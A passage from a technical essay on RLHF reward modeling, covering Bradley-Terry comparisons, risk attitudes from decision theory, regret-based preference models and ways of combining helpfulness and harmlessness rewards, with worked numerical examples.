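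Kallus's theorem leaves the same things open. If choice rates followed one link function across all requests, and if the rewards behind them were the ones the developer would want to add up, comparisons would contain all the information needed to choose the best model. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes error-free labels, which leave no choice rates to analyse. A defender of Bradley-Terry can therefore reply that real people don't always choose the same way, and that how often they choose each option supplies the missing information.

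Whitfill and Slocum answer that defence by contrasting a spelling error with dangerous medical advice. In a fuller version of the example, one model corrects a critical medical error while its rival improves the spelling and style of two other answers, so the rival wins on two requests out of three. They value the medical correction at 100 units and the other two improvements at 0.2 each. If 99% of people prefer the better answer in all three cases, Bradley-Terry gives each improvement a lead of 4.6. The rival then gains 9.2 and the first model 4.6, so training would favour the rival by two to one, even though it should lose by 250 to one on the values Whitfill and Slocum assign.

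Comparing answers to the same request could expose this mistake. Suppose an answer to a medical question contains both a misspelling and dangerous advice. When shown the original beside a version with only the spelling corrected, 99% of people prefer the correction, and 99% also do so when only the advice is corrected. Under Bradley-Terry, or any other link function that satisfies Debreu's condition, people should then split evenly between the two corrected versions. In reality, almost everyone would choose the one with correct advice and a misspelling. However, the improvements that compete during training usually belong to different requests, and labelers aren't asked to compare answers across requests.

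The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same request. A developer could instead ask people whether they would rather have the better answer to request 1 or to request 2. This question is still ordinal, and their choice would settle the two-model case in the proof. Real models are harder to compare this way because they differ on a vast number of requests at once. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide which of two commercial models they prefer.

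Under the theorem, training on order alone can still work. If one model is better on every request, order is enough to identify it, so the damage depends on how often training improves some answers at the expense of others. To estimate how often this happens, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

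In standard DPO, the model starts out identical to the reference model, so the implicit rewards of both answers are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. A pair can end above that value only if the trained model's implicit reward ranks the two answers the wrong way round. The 27% figure therefore amounts to an error rate, with a margin of about nine points either way for a sample of 100. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another about as often, so on some of these pairs a second labeler might have agreed with the model's ranking. It is more telling that the loss on some examples rose steadily throughout training. Training did make results worse on some pairs while improving them on others, and nothing in the data indicated which pairs mattered more. The experiment doesn't show how many of these trade-offs a developer would have rejected.

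### Strength of preference and gamble utility

Someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues use this example to argue that a system facing risk needs to know the strength of people's preferences. This assumes that strength of preference determines which gambles are worth taking, a claim economists and decision theorists have debated for decades.

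*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces the dispute to 1909, when Vilfredo Pareto remarked that a consumer might be able to tell whether a move from one basket of goods to another brings more satisfaction than some other move. He dismissed such judgments as too imprecise for science. In the 1930s the mathematician Franz Alt showed that consistent judgments of this kind yield a cardinal scale. The economist Roy Allen objected that such judgments cannot be expressed through choices and rest on introspection or on asking people about their experience.

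Gamble utility doesn't avoid the objection, even though it is a cardinal scale derived from choices. Baccelli and Mongin explain that it is cardinal only relative to a particular way of evaluating gambles, which is averaging. In the coding example, ranking gambles by the average of the rewards 0, 3 and 4 gives the same order as ranking them by the probability-weighted geometric mean of the corresponding Bradley-Terry strengths, 1, 20 and 55. The step from the patch up to the rewrite is a third as large as the step from the broken program up to the patch on the reward scale, but almost twice as large on the strength scale. Because both methods imply the same choices between gambles, no such choice can show which scale better reflects how much people care about each step.

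Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, treat the two scales as separate facts about a person. They imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip for eight oranges or none. The flip yields four oranges on average, so this person is risk-averse by the usual definition. But suppose the person feels that going from none to three oranges is as great an improvement as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway between none and eight on their strength-of-preference scale, and so is the coin flip's average. Extra oranges matter less and less to this person, but risk itself doesn't affect the choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

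If the same person accepted two oranges instead of the flip, they would be relatively risk-averse, because they would give up some strength of preference to avoid the gamble. If they insisted on three and a half, they would be relatively risk-seeking, though still risk-averse in oranges.

In mathematical terms, let v(x) be the strength scale and u(x) the gamble utility of x oranges, and write u as a function g of v. Then

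−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−g″/g′)

The left side is economists' standard measure of risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly the value of each extra orange falls, and the second contains the person's attitude to risk itself. When g is a straight line, the second term is zero and the two scales coincide.

The economist John Harsanyi held that gamble utility and strength of preference should coincide. A good argument for his position starts from an outcome B that lies exactly halfway between C and A in strength of preference. A person who swaps a sure B for a coin flip gains the step from B to A if it lands heads, and loses the equal step from C to B if it lands tails. Only one of these can happen, so it is hard to see why the size of one step should depend on what the other side of the coin would have brought. If it doesn't, the two steps cancel out and the person should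 be indifferent between the flip and a sure B. Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, makes this independence a key assumption in his conditions for reading gamble utility as strength of preference.

In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the classical notion of measurable utility, as an amount of satisfaction, from the newer notion derived from gambles. Dyer and Sarin report that he and others refused to treat the two as the same because risk plays no part in the axioms for strength of preference. A scale built only from outcomes that are certain may contain no information about how a person feels about uncertainty. Dyer and Sarin add that the axioms of expected utility do not include Sarin's independence condition. Someone can satisfy all the expected-utility axioms and still feel that a broken program is worse when they could have had a safe patch.

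A follower of Harsanyi can reply that a broken program with regret is a different outcome from a broken program without it, and should have its own place on the strength scale. That restores the argument, but labelers who compare finished programs don't know what alternatives the assistant turned down, so the comparisons used to train a reward model could not measure the regret.

David Bell and Howard Raiffa took a position between these two, rejecting the claim that the scales are identical but arguing that a rational person's relative attitude to risk should be constant. For a relatively risk-averse person, gamble utility is then proportional to −exp(−kv), with the same positive k at every level of v. If k is negative, the person is relatively risk-seeking and the leading minus sign disappears. If k is zero, gamble utility is a straight-line function of v. One attraction of these curves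 is that raising v by the same amount for every outcome never changes which gamble the person prefers.

The value of k matters a lot in the coding example. Suppose, generously, that the Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 3 and 4 measure strength of preference perfectly. People with k = 0 want at least a 75% chance of success before the assistant attempts the rewrite. Those with k = 0.5 want at least 90%, and those with k = −0.5 accept 54%. Yet all three groups could give the same answers whenever they are asked which of two finished programs is better, or by how much.

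In a field study of 253 Dutch farmers who faced uncertain prices, Smidts (1997), *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, tested whether the two scales coincide by measuring both, then repeated the measurements the following year. An exponential relation between gamble utility and strength of preference, the form that Bell and Raiffa had argued for, fit the data clearly better than a straight line. The farmers differed considerably in whether they were risk-averse or risk-seeking, and in how strongly. Most were relatively risk-seeking, so a system that averaged their strengths of preference would have been more cautious than they were.

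The study is good evidence that the two scales can differ in practice, at least for professionals facing a familiar kind of risk. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi, whose claim was about how people ought to choose. The repeated measurements also suggest that k would be hard to estimate for individuals. The farmers' attitudes showed no statistically significant change between the two years, but the correlation between a farmer's first and second measurements was low. A developer might learn something useful about a population this way but little about what a particular user would want.

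Dyer and Sarin conjectured that a person's relative attitude to risk stays the same across different kinds of outcome, at least while the person is acting in the same role. If so, a developer could ask about gambles on a kind of outcome where people find the questions easy, then apply the resulting k to other kinds. Their example is a car buyer who can answer questions about gambles on price but not about gambles on appearance. They offered this as a hypothesis, and Smidts's study doesn't test it because the farmers answered only about prices.

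RLHF implicitly sets k to zero. Lambert and colleagues list several assumptions that RLHF has inherited, including that all preferences can be quantified and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. Treating rewards as gamble utility is a more specific assumption. If Bradley-Terry rewards measure strength of preference, averaging them makes the system relatively risk-neutral on behalf of everyone whose choices went into them. If they don't, the system is risk-neutral on a scale that may not correspond to anything people care about. A developer could avoid the question of strength by assuming that choice rates reveal gamble utility directly, but comparisons of finished outputs can't confirm that assumption about gambles either.

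### Attitudes to risk that no utility scale can express

Harsanyi, Ellsberg, and Bell and Raiffa disagree about where utilities come from, but their positions are all compatible with expected utility theory. They accept that a person with the right utilities will rank gambles by their average utility. Lara Buchak argues that a reasonable person may care about risk in a way that no choice of utilities can represent. A gamble has features that none of its outcomes has, such as how bad its worst case is and how widely its results are spread. Two people can agree about how good and how likely every outcome is, yet differ about how much a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of disaster, and on Buchak's view neither need be mistaken.

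Allais's pair of choices, adapted here to the coding assistant, shows the difference. In the first choice, the assistant can make the patch for certain or take an option with a 10% chance of the rewrite, an 89% chance of the patch and a 1% chance of a broken program. In the second, it can take an 11% chance of the patch or a 10% chance of the rewrite, and either option otherwise ends in a broken program. Many people would take the certain patch in the first choice and the 10% chance of the rewrite in the second.

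No set of utilities can produce that pattern. If the broken program has a utility of 0, preferring the certain patch in the first choice means that 0.11 times the utility of the patch is greater than 0.10 times the utility of the rewrite. Preferring the rewrite in the second choice means the opposite. Changing k or replacing the link function alters the two utilities but can't make both inequalities true.

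Buchak's theory allows the pattern. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 3 and 4, and each increase from one reward to the next is weighted by the square of the probability of getting at least the higher reward. The certain patch is then worth 3, which beats the alternative at 0.99² × 3 + 0.10² × 1, or about 2.95. In the second choice, the 10% chance of the rewrite is worth 0.040, which beats the 11% chance of the patch at 0.036. A policy that ranks options by average reward would choose the riskier option both times. The economist John Quiggin proposed a theory of this general form in 1982.

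Supporters of expected utility have a strong reply based on planning. Suppose the first choice unfolds in two stages. There is an 89% chance that the assistant will have to make the patch anyway. Otherwise it can choose between the patch and an attempted rewrite that succeeds 10 times out of 11. Beforehand, an assistant that squares probabilities prefers to plan on the patch in either case. Once it learns that it has a choice, the attempted rewrite is worth (10/11)² × 4, or about 3.3, which beats the patch's 3. It therefore abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for what it has learned. An assistant that averages utilities never does this. Buchak's defenders can answer that a person may commit to a plan and carry it out, and that the temptation to reconsider doesn't show that the original concern about the worst case was unreasonable.

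Another argument for averaging is especially strong for a widely used assistant, which may face similar choices thousands of times. Over ten thousand independent rewrites, the proportion that fail will be very close to the expected proportion, so a developer who cares about the total has little remaining risk. The argument is weaker for the owner of a single program, who takes the gamble once. It also fails for the developer if one hidden flaw can make thousands of rewrites fail together.

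Allais's choices involve probabilities of 1%, 10% and 89%, whereas a labeler who compares two finished programs sees no probabilities. When the options being compared are themselves lotteries, Ryan credits John Dagsvik with conditions under which differences on a scale can determine how often people choose one lottery over another, while the average on that same scale ranks the lotteries.

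## Comparing options whose results are uncertain

A labeler who compares two lotteries must consider probabilities, so a reward model fitted to such choices could in principle learn what odds people will accept. The simplest way to fit one is to keep the logistic curve and give each lottery the average reward of its outcomes. The log-odds of choosing one lottery over another then equal the difference between their average rewards. Economists have long used this formula to estimate how risk-averse people are, but it can predict that a more risk-averse person will choose the safe option less often.

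### Why cautious people can look undecided

Consider a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or $10. Economists often describe a person's caution with a single number, g, and the utility function

u(x) = (x^(1−g) − 1) / (1 − g), or ln x when g = 1

A person with g = 0 is risk-neutral in dollars, and a higher g means more caution. The name for this pattern is constant relative risk aversion, because doubling every payment also doubles the certainty equivalent. ("Relative" refers here to the amount of money, not to strength of preference as it did for Dyer and Sarin.)

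The table shows how often people with different values of g should choose the sure $40. The third column applies the logistic curve to the difference in expected utility. The last column applies it to the difference between $40 and the flip's certainty equivalent, with each $10 adding 1 to the log-odds.

| g | Certainty equivalent of the flip | Share choosing $40, from expected utility | Share choosing $40, from certainty equivalents |
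|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55.00 | almost 0% | 18% |
| 1 | $31.60 | 55.8% | 70% |
| 2 | $18.20 | 50.7% | 90% |
| 3 | $14.10 | 50.1% | 93% |

A person with g = 3 would trade the flip for about $14, yet the expected-utility formula predicts that they will choose almost at random between the flip and $40. This happens because one more dollar at $40 adds 1 to utility when g is 0, but only 1/40 when g is 1 and 1/1,600 when g is 2. The logistic curve turns a utility gap of 1 into a 73% choice rate whatever g is, so the same gap in dollars produces choices closer to 50/50 as g rises.

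This makes it hard to infer how cautious a person is from their choices. Someone with g = 0.65 values the flip at $39.64 and someone with g = 2 values it at $18.18, but the formula predicts that both will take the $40 about 51% of the time. No value of g gives a share above 56%, so the economist could not account for a person who took the $40 nine times out of ten without also changing the unit.

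Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, traces the problem to the definition of risk aversion. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so the definition does not imply that a more risk-averse person has a larger difference in utility between a safe and a risky option. However, a ratio of utility differences does grow with risk aversion. In the example, the utility step from $10 to $40 divided by the step from $10 to $100 rises from 0.33 at g = 0 to 0.60, 0.83 and 0.95 as g increases. Wilcox therefore divides each utility difference by the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes on offer in that choice. On a well-known set of experimental data, this "contextual utility" model explained choices at least as well as its rivals and predicted new ones especially well.

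*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that when independent random errors from the same distribution are added to the utilities, the reversal occurs with every pair of gambles in which less cautious people prefer one and more cautious people the other. This holds for this family of utility functions and another common one. One of the paper's examples offers $5 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. Everyone with g above 0.19 prefers the $5, but the predicted share choosing the gamble starts to rise once g passes 0.75.

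They also estimated g from the choices of 253 people in Denmark. The usual formula gave 0.66 for the whole group, while a model without the reversal gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. The researchers' alternative, the random parameter model, puts the randomness in g, so a person's caution varies from one moment to the next. In the coin-flip example, the person takes the $40 whenever g is above about 0.64, so a higher typical g can only make them choose it more often.

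### When a weaker preference is reasonable

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept that the usual formula is faulty but think its critics ask too much of a replacement. The critics want more cautious people to choose the safer gamble more often in every pair that can be ordered by risk, but in some pairs the most cautious people have little reason to care which gamble they get.

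Suppose one gamble pays $70 or $10 on a coin flip, and a riskier one replaces the $70 with a second flip that pays $100 or $40. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two. A moderately cautious person prefers the first. An extremely cautious person is nearly indifferent, because they look almost entirely at the worst outcome, which is $10 in both. One measure of the preference's strength is the amount that must be added to every outcome of the riskier gamble to make it equally good. That amount is 93 cents at a caution level of g = 0.5, 90 cents at g = 1, 32 cents at g = 2 and 8 cents at g = 3. If very cautious people choose almost at random here, this pair of gambles is a poor test of caution, and the formula that predicts their behaviour may be fine.

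Keffert and Schweizer call this amount the compensating premium. They require choice rates to rise with caution only for pairs in which the premium rises too. This requirement does not apply to the double coin flip, but it still rules out the formula's behaviour in the first example, because a choice between a sure sum and a gamble always meets their condition. Pairs of two-outcome gambles with the same probabilities also meet it, at least for the two usual families of utility functions. Such pairs make up much of the experimental literature.

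The condition also shows that comparing certainty equivalents can fail when both options are risky, although it works whenever one option is certain, as in the table. One standard question offers equal chances of 4,500 and 50 or equal chances of 2,500 and 1,000. The gap between the certainty equivalents is about 1,107 at g = 1 and peaks at about 1,344 when g is 1.67. As g rises further, the gap shrinks towards 950, the difference between the two worst outcomes, so the predicted share choosing the safer gamble falls. Keffert and Schweizer found such reversals in 36 of the 40 pairs that the Danish participants had faced, and the other four were choices between sure sums.

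They propose adding the random error to the premium instead. For the sure $40 and the flip, the premiums are $5.21, $14.24 and $19.12 at g = 1, 2 and 3. If each $10 of premium again adds 1 to the log-odds, the shares choosing the $40 are 63%, 81% and 87%. This model satisfies their condition by construction. They don't claim that it describes people better than the random parameter model, and they expect different kinds of mistakes to need different models.

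### What this means for a reward model

Instead of using g, a reward model learns a reward for each outcome, and the scale of those rewards can grow until the predicted choices are as decisive as the real ones. Conte and Hey defend the economists' formula in a similar way in *REDRUM*. They argue that the reversal is a real concern only under restrictive assumptions about the noise, since a precision parameter estimated together with g absorbs the changes in scale. They add that distortions may remain when the effective scale differs between groups of tasks.

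The defence is fairly convincing for one person answering one kind of question, but weaker for a group of people. When Keffert and Schweizer used a separate noise level for each Danish participant, the usual formula produced estimates mostly in line with those of other models. When they used one noise level for all the participants, the formula compressed the estimates into a narrow range. Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everybody's choices, on tasks as different as poetry and tax advice, so it is closer to the shared-noise case, where the defence fails.

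A free unit doesn't make the formula true, either. To get an idea of how far risky comparisons would help, imagine labelers who all have g = 1 and choose by comparing certainty equivalents, as in the last column of the table. Between sure sums, they choose $40 over $10 in 95.3% of cases and $100 over $40 in 99.8%. Bradley-Terry then assigns rewards of 0, 3 and 9 to $10, $40 and $100, so reward is linear in dollars. A policy trained on these rewards would give up a sure $40 for a one-in-three chance of $100, with $10 otherwise, whereas the labelers would want a 60% chance of the $100.

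The data now also includes comparisons between the $40 and the coin flip, and these labelers choose the $40 in 70% of them. The rest of the data is divided equally between the two pairs of sure sums. All the rewards are fitted together by maximum likelihood.

| Share of comparisons that include the flip | Chance of $100 needed to give up $40 |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 5% | 46% |
| One third | 57% |
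| (What the labelers want) | 60% |

Risky comparisons help a great deal, even with the wrong formula for the noise. But no set of rewards can then fit all three choice rates, and maximum likelihood fits the more common kind of comparison more closely, so the policy's attitude to risk depends on how many risky comparisons the developer included. If the developer instead varied the odds until people split evenly between the two options, they would hardly need a formula for the noise.

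### When labelers see only one result

Labelers in RLHF rarely compare lotteries. They see how each attempt turned out, but not how else it might have turned out. In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They tested the system that Christiano and colleagues built for risk alignment in simple gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small map of squares. They concluded that the way the queries are structured may leave the preference data with no information about risk, and that the learning algorithm has no explicit notion of risk either. Neglect of risk is common in this field. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) observe in *RA-PbRL* that most methods aim for the highest average reward.

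In the coding assistant example, people choose an attempted rewrite over the patch 73.1% of the time when the rewrite works and 4.7% of the time when it breaks the program. They aren't shown the probability of success, p, so we can't infer from their labels how high p would have to be for them to prefer attempting the rewrite.

A reward model still ends up with some threshold, and which one depends on what the model takes as input. If it reads the finished program, it learns the familiar rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and the policy attempts the rewrite when p is above 0.75. But a reward model may have only the decision to go on, for example an answer that recommends a rewrite, which the labeler then tries out before judging it. The model has to give every such recommendation the same reward, whether or not the rewrite worked. People choose the rewrite over the patch at an overall rate of

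0.731p + 0.047(1 − p)

This reaches 50% when p is 0.66, so the policy starts recommending the rewrite there. The straight-line link function gave the same threshold for these choice rates because it also averages the choice rates instead of their log-odds. Leaving the outcome out of the model's input raises the accepted risk of a broken program from one in four to one in three, even though the labels and the Bradley-Terry formula are unchanged.

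### Judging results or judging decisions

So far the labelers have judged only outcomes, but they might also judge whether the assistant's choice was sensible given what it could have known. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, compares two accounts of what people judge when they watch a short segment of behaviour.

The usual account assumes that people respond to the total reward collected during the segment, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these totals. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best available:

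regret = sum over steps of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest average total reward obtainable from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in s and then acting as well as possible. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best available. The log-odds of preferring one segment to another equal the second segment's regret minus the first's.

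In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip, because that car has lost nothing yet and the second has incurred a small penalty. Regret favours the second clip, because that car was driven as well as possible from where it started.

The two accounts differ further when results are uncertain. If the coding assistant has a 90% chance of completing the rewrite, attempting it has an average reward of 3.6, while the patch has a reward of 3. The attempt is then the better decision, with zero regret against 0.6 for the patch. If the attempt fails, labelers who judge by the sum of rewards choose the broken program over the patch 4.7% of the time. Labelers who judge by regret choose the attempt 65% of the time, whether it fails or succeeds.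 If half the labelers judge each way, the failed attempt is chosen about 35% of the time, and the labels given to the reward model don't show that labelers used two different criteria.

Judgments of decisions can carry information about risk that judgments of results lack. Labelers who want a 90% chance of success, and who know that an attempt had only an 80% chance, will mark it down even if it worked. Rewards of 0, 3 and 4 are inconsistent with that judgment, because they give the attempt an expected reward of 3.2, which is higher than the patch's 3. A reward model fitted on the assumption that labels reflect regret would have to move the patch's reward closer to the rewrite's, which is the right correction.

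Knox and colleagues prove a related result. With unlimited comparisons of all possible segments of a given length, generated according to regret, any reward function that fits best has the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds even if labelers never make a mistake. They show that the sum of rewards offers no such guarantee in three cases:

- Labelers make no mistakes. Their choices then give only an order, which leaves the threshold for the rewrite open.
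- Attempts can last for different lengths of time. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but it can change whether finishing quickly is a good idea.
- Segments last a single step, so that they show nothing about how much later rewards should count.

The guarantee applies to optimal policies in the task that the labelers watched. If that task involves no chance, many reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank gambles differently. Even when the task does involve chance, a labeler's choice about a single gamble with an 80% chance of success shows only whether the labeler's threshold for taking it is above or below 80%. Regret is calculated from averages, so there may be no reward function that fits a labeler who gives extra weight to the worst case, as Lara Buchak's theory allows.

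People must also be able to recognise a good decision, which is harder the less they know about the task. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices better than the sum of rewards did, and led to better policies. This is good evidence that people look beyond the points scored in a clip. But the experiment used a gridworld where the effect of every action was certain, so it gives no evidence about how people treat luck. The researchers suspected that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or interface design could influence which they judge.

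### Teaching people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested that suspicion in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants learned how to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid and how many points each event was worth, then compared pairs of short routes. Because the researchers knew the points, they could calculate how well each account predicted the answers and whether rewards learned from those answers led to good driving.

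In the first experiment, participants saw each route's sum of rewards or its regret but were not told to use it. In the second, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery task and then judged routes for a spaceship with a different scoring system. The last two experiments changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by sums, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

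| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards sum of rewards | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train, then switch task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Reword the question, task with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

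Rewards learned from the influenced answers usually led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. But training people to judge by sums made the learned rewards worse, even though people followed the instruction. Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the spaceship task, probably because those participants reported more trouble concentrating and the untrained group already judged largely by regret, which left little room for a shift.

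The last experiment is the most relevant to gambles. The researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to another tunnel at random, which were worth entering only when the vehicle was far from the goal. One group got the question about decision-making. Another was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck, as well as the points collected. Neither question significantly shifted people towards its target, but the second unintentionally moved them significantly towards regret. With ten people per group, and tests that compare individual answers, this is weak evidence about any particular wording. It does suggest that developers can't assume people will understand a question as intended.

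Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. That is a fair description for the choice between judging results and judging decisions, because "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous and a clearer question helps people answer the one the developer has in mind. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. The two together are more informative than either alone, because judgments of results show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

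The researchers state that they do not address risk aversion. Their design could not have revealed it, because they fixed the points in advance and defined the best action as the one with the highest average score. If a cautious participant disliked the tunnels, their answers would have fitted the regret account less well. If training then taught that person to calculate regret from average points, their answers would fit better and the data would no longer show their caution. Likewise, if people labeling a coding assistant's rewrites learned to judge them by average reward, their labels would not show their caution, and would support a threshold of 75% because the instructions had contained it.

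Telling labelers the odds and letting them decide whether the risk was worth taking would avoid this. People in the tunnel experiment knew that every exit was equally likely. But someone reviewing a broken program usually doesn't know the odds, and may well conclude from the failure that the rewrite was never likely to work.

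## Trade-offs between qualities and between people

The examples so far used one reward for a single kind of result that everyone valued alike. But developers want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and the people who compare answers often disagree. Policy training needs a single number for each answer, so developers usually add the scores for each quality and pool everyone's comparisons. Adding the scores determines how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm, and pooling the comparisons determines how many mildly pleased users make up for one who is badly served.

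### Adding up qualities

A common method is to train one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness, then train the policy on a weighted sum:

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

If w is 0.5, one extra unit of helpfulness makes up for the loss of one unit of harmlessness, whether the answer was perfectly safe or already dangerous. If w is 0.6, one extra unit of helpfulness makes up for the loss of 1.5 units.

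These units are log-odds, so they depend on how consistently people choose as well as on what they value. Suppose labelers pick the safer of two answers 95% of the time, which gives it a lead of 2.9 on safety. If they were more hurried and picked it only 85% of the time, the lead would be 1.7. If safety and helpfulness had equal weight, and the other answer led by 2 on helpfulness, that answer would lose in the first case and win in the second, even though nobody's view of the harm had changed.

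Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example of two answers that get the same score from a plain sum. People would prefer the first answer to a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities. They would prefer the second to the reference 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.4 for both answers, even though only the first is good on both qualities.

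Their remedy starts from a definition. An answer is good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same request, and under Bradley-Terry the probability of that is the logistic function of r − r_ref. They want a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the chance that the answer is good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(reward/β) instead, so with β = 1 the reward has to be the logarithm of that chance:

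u = log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) )

This curve rises almost one for one with the original reward far below the reference, but it soon flattens above the reference. If people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on the original rewards multiplies the odds of writing the second answer rather than the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues think a person would hardly notice the difference between the answers and doubt that a reward model can measure it.

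Adding the transformed rewards for two qualities gives the log of the chance that an answer is good on both, if the two judgments are independent for any given answer. In the example, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training now favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

They tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's published comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum beat the plain sum, even with the best of the nine weights they tried for the plain sum. It won even when the policy had moved only a little from the starting model, which leaves little room for exploiting errors in the reward model. This is fairly good evidence that the shape of the curve matters, and not just the weights. However, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's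 median on both qualities, and this test suits a method designed to find answers that are good on both.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function for a good such as bread. More bread is always better, each extra piece adds less than the last, the gain shrinks to nothing as bread becomes unlimited, and the first crumb is worth an enormous amount to someone who is starving. The Inada transformation has two parts, which meet at a threshold t:

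- above t, the reward r becomes u(r − t + 1), where u is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function with caution level g;
- at or below t, it becomes m × (r − t), a straight line with slope m.

They trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model and transformed only the harmlessness reward. They set m = 2, t = 0 and g = 1, which makes the upper part a logarithm. A larger Gemma model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The new model won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% of those on helpfulness. Since 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, the larger model rated the new model's answers safer in about 34% of all cases and less safe in about 11%.

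The logarithmic curve above the threshold may contribute little to the improvement. When the researchers replaced it with a straight line of slope 1 and kept the steeper penalty below the threshold, the win rates were 65% and 60%. If ties count as half a win, this version scores slightly higher than the logarithmic one on average over the two qualities. When they kept the logarithm but lowered the penalty slope to 1, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model started dodging questions. It is odd that a lighter penalty for harm would make a model more evasive, and the researchers report that the results are somewhat sensitive to these settings.

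The transformation changes how much helpfulness is needed to offset a loss of harmlessness. Below the threshold, it takes two units of helpfulness to offset the loss of one unit of harmlessness. At three units above the threshold, offsetting a small loss takes only a quarter as much helpfulness per unit. Because the function is a straight line below the threshold, it does not steepen as the last Inada condition requires, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still make up for any amount of harm.

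A fixed threshold of zero is questionable too, because Bradley-Terry lets the reward's zero point vary from one request to the next. Wang and colleagues tried a constant reference of zero on the helpfulness task, and it did worse than no transformation. They instead set a separate reference for each request, for example at the 85th percentile of the rewards for the starting model's answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard a single threshold as more principled and easier to scale. Zero may have been a sensible level for their harmlessness model.

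### A risk attitude chosen by the designer

Applying a nonlinear transformation to the reward also changes which risks a policy takes. In the coding example, a broken program, a patch and a working rewrite have rewards of 0, 3 and 4, so a policy that maximises average reward attempts the rewrite when its chance of success is above 0.75. The table gives this threshold after each transformation, with g = 1 and m = 2 for the Inada curve.

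| Reference or threshold placed at | Log-sigmoid | Inada |
|---|---|---|
| The broken program | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The patch | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| The rewrite | 0.81 | 0.75 |

A developer could therefore move the policy's threshold anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95 without asking people any more questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose g, m and t by searching a small grid for the highest average of the two win rates, rather than estimating g from people's choices as economists do. Their judge compared only finished answers, so the resulting caution is a by-product of the search.

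When an action can lead to more than one answer, adding the curves together assumes that it doesn't matter whether good results on different qualities occur in the same answer. Suppose one action leads, on a coin flip, to an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each quality or to one with a 10% chance on each. A second action leads, also on a coin flip, to an answer with a 90% chance on helpfulness and 10% on harmlessness, or the reverse. The first action produces an answer that is good on both qualities 41% of the time, and the second does so only 9% of the time. The average of the summed logarithms is the same for both actions, so the summed reward favors neither. Any sum of separate rewards, transformed or not, has this property, because its average depends only on how each quality is distributed on its own. The log-sigmoid sum can therefore be read as "good on both" for a single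 answer, but not for a gamble between answers.

### Learning how each feature counts

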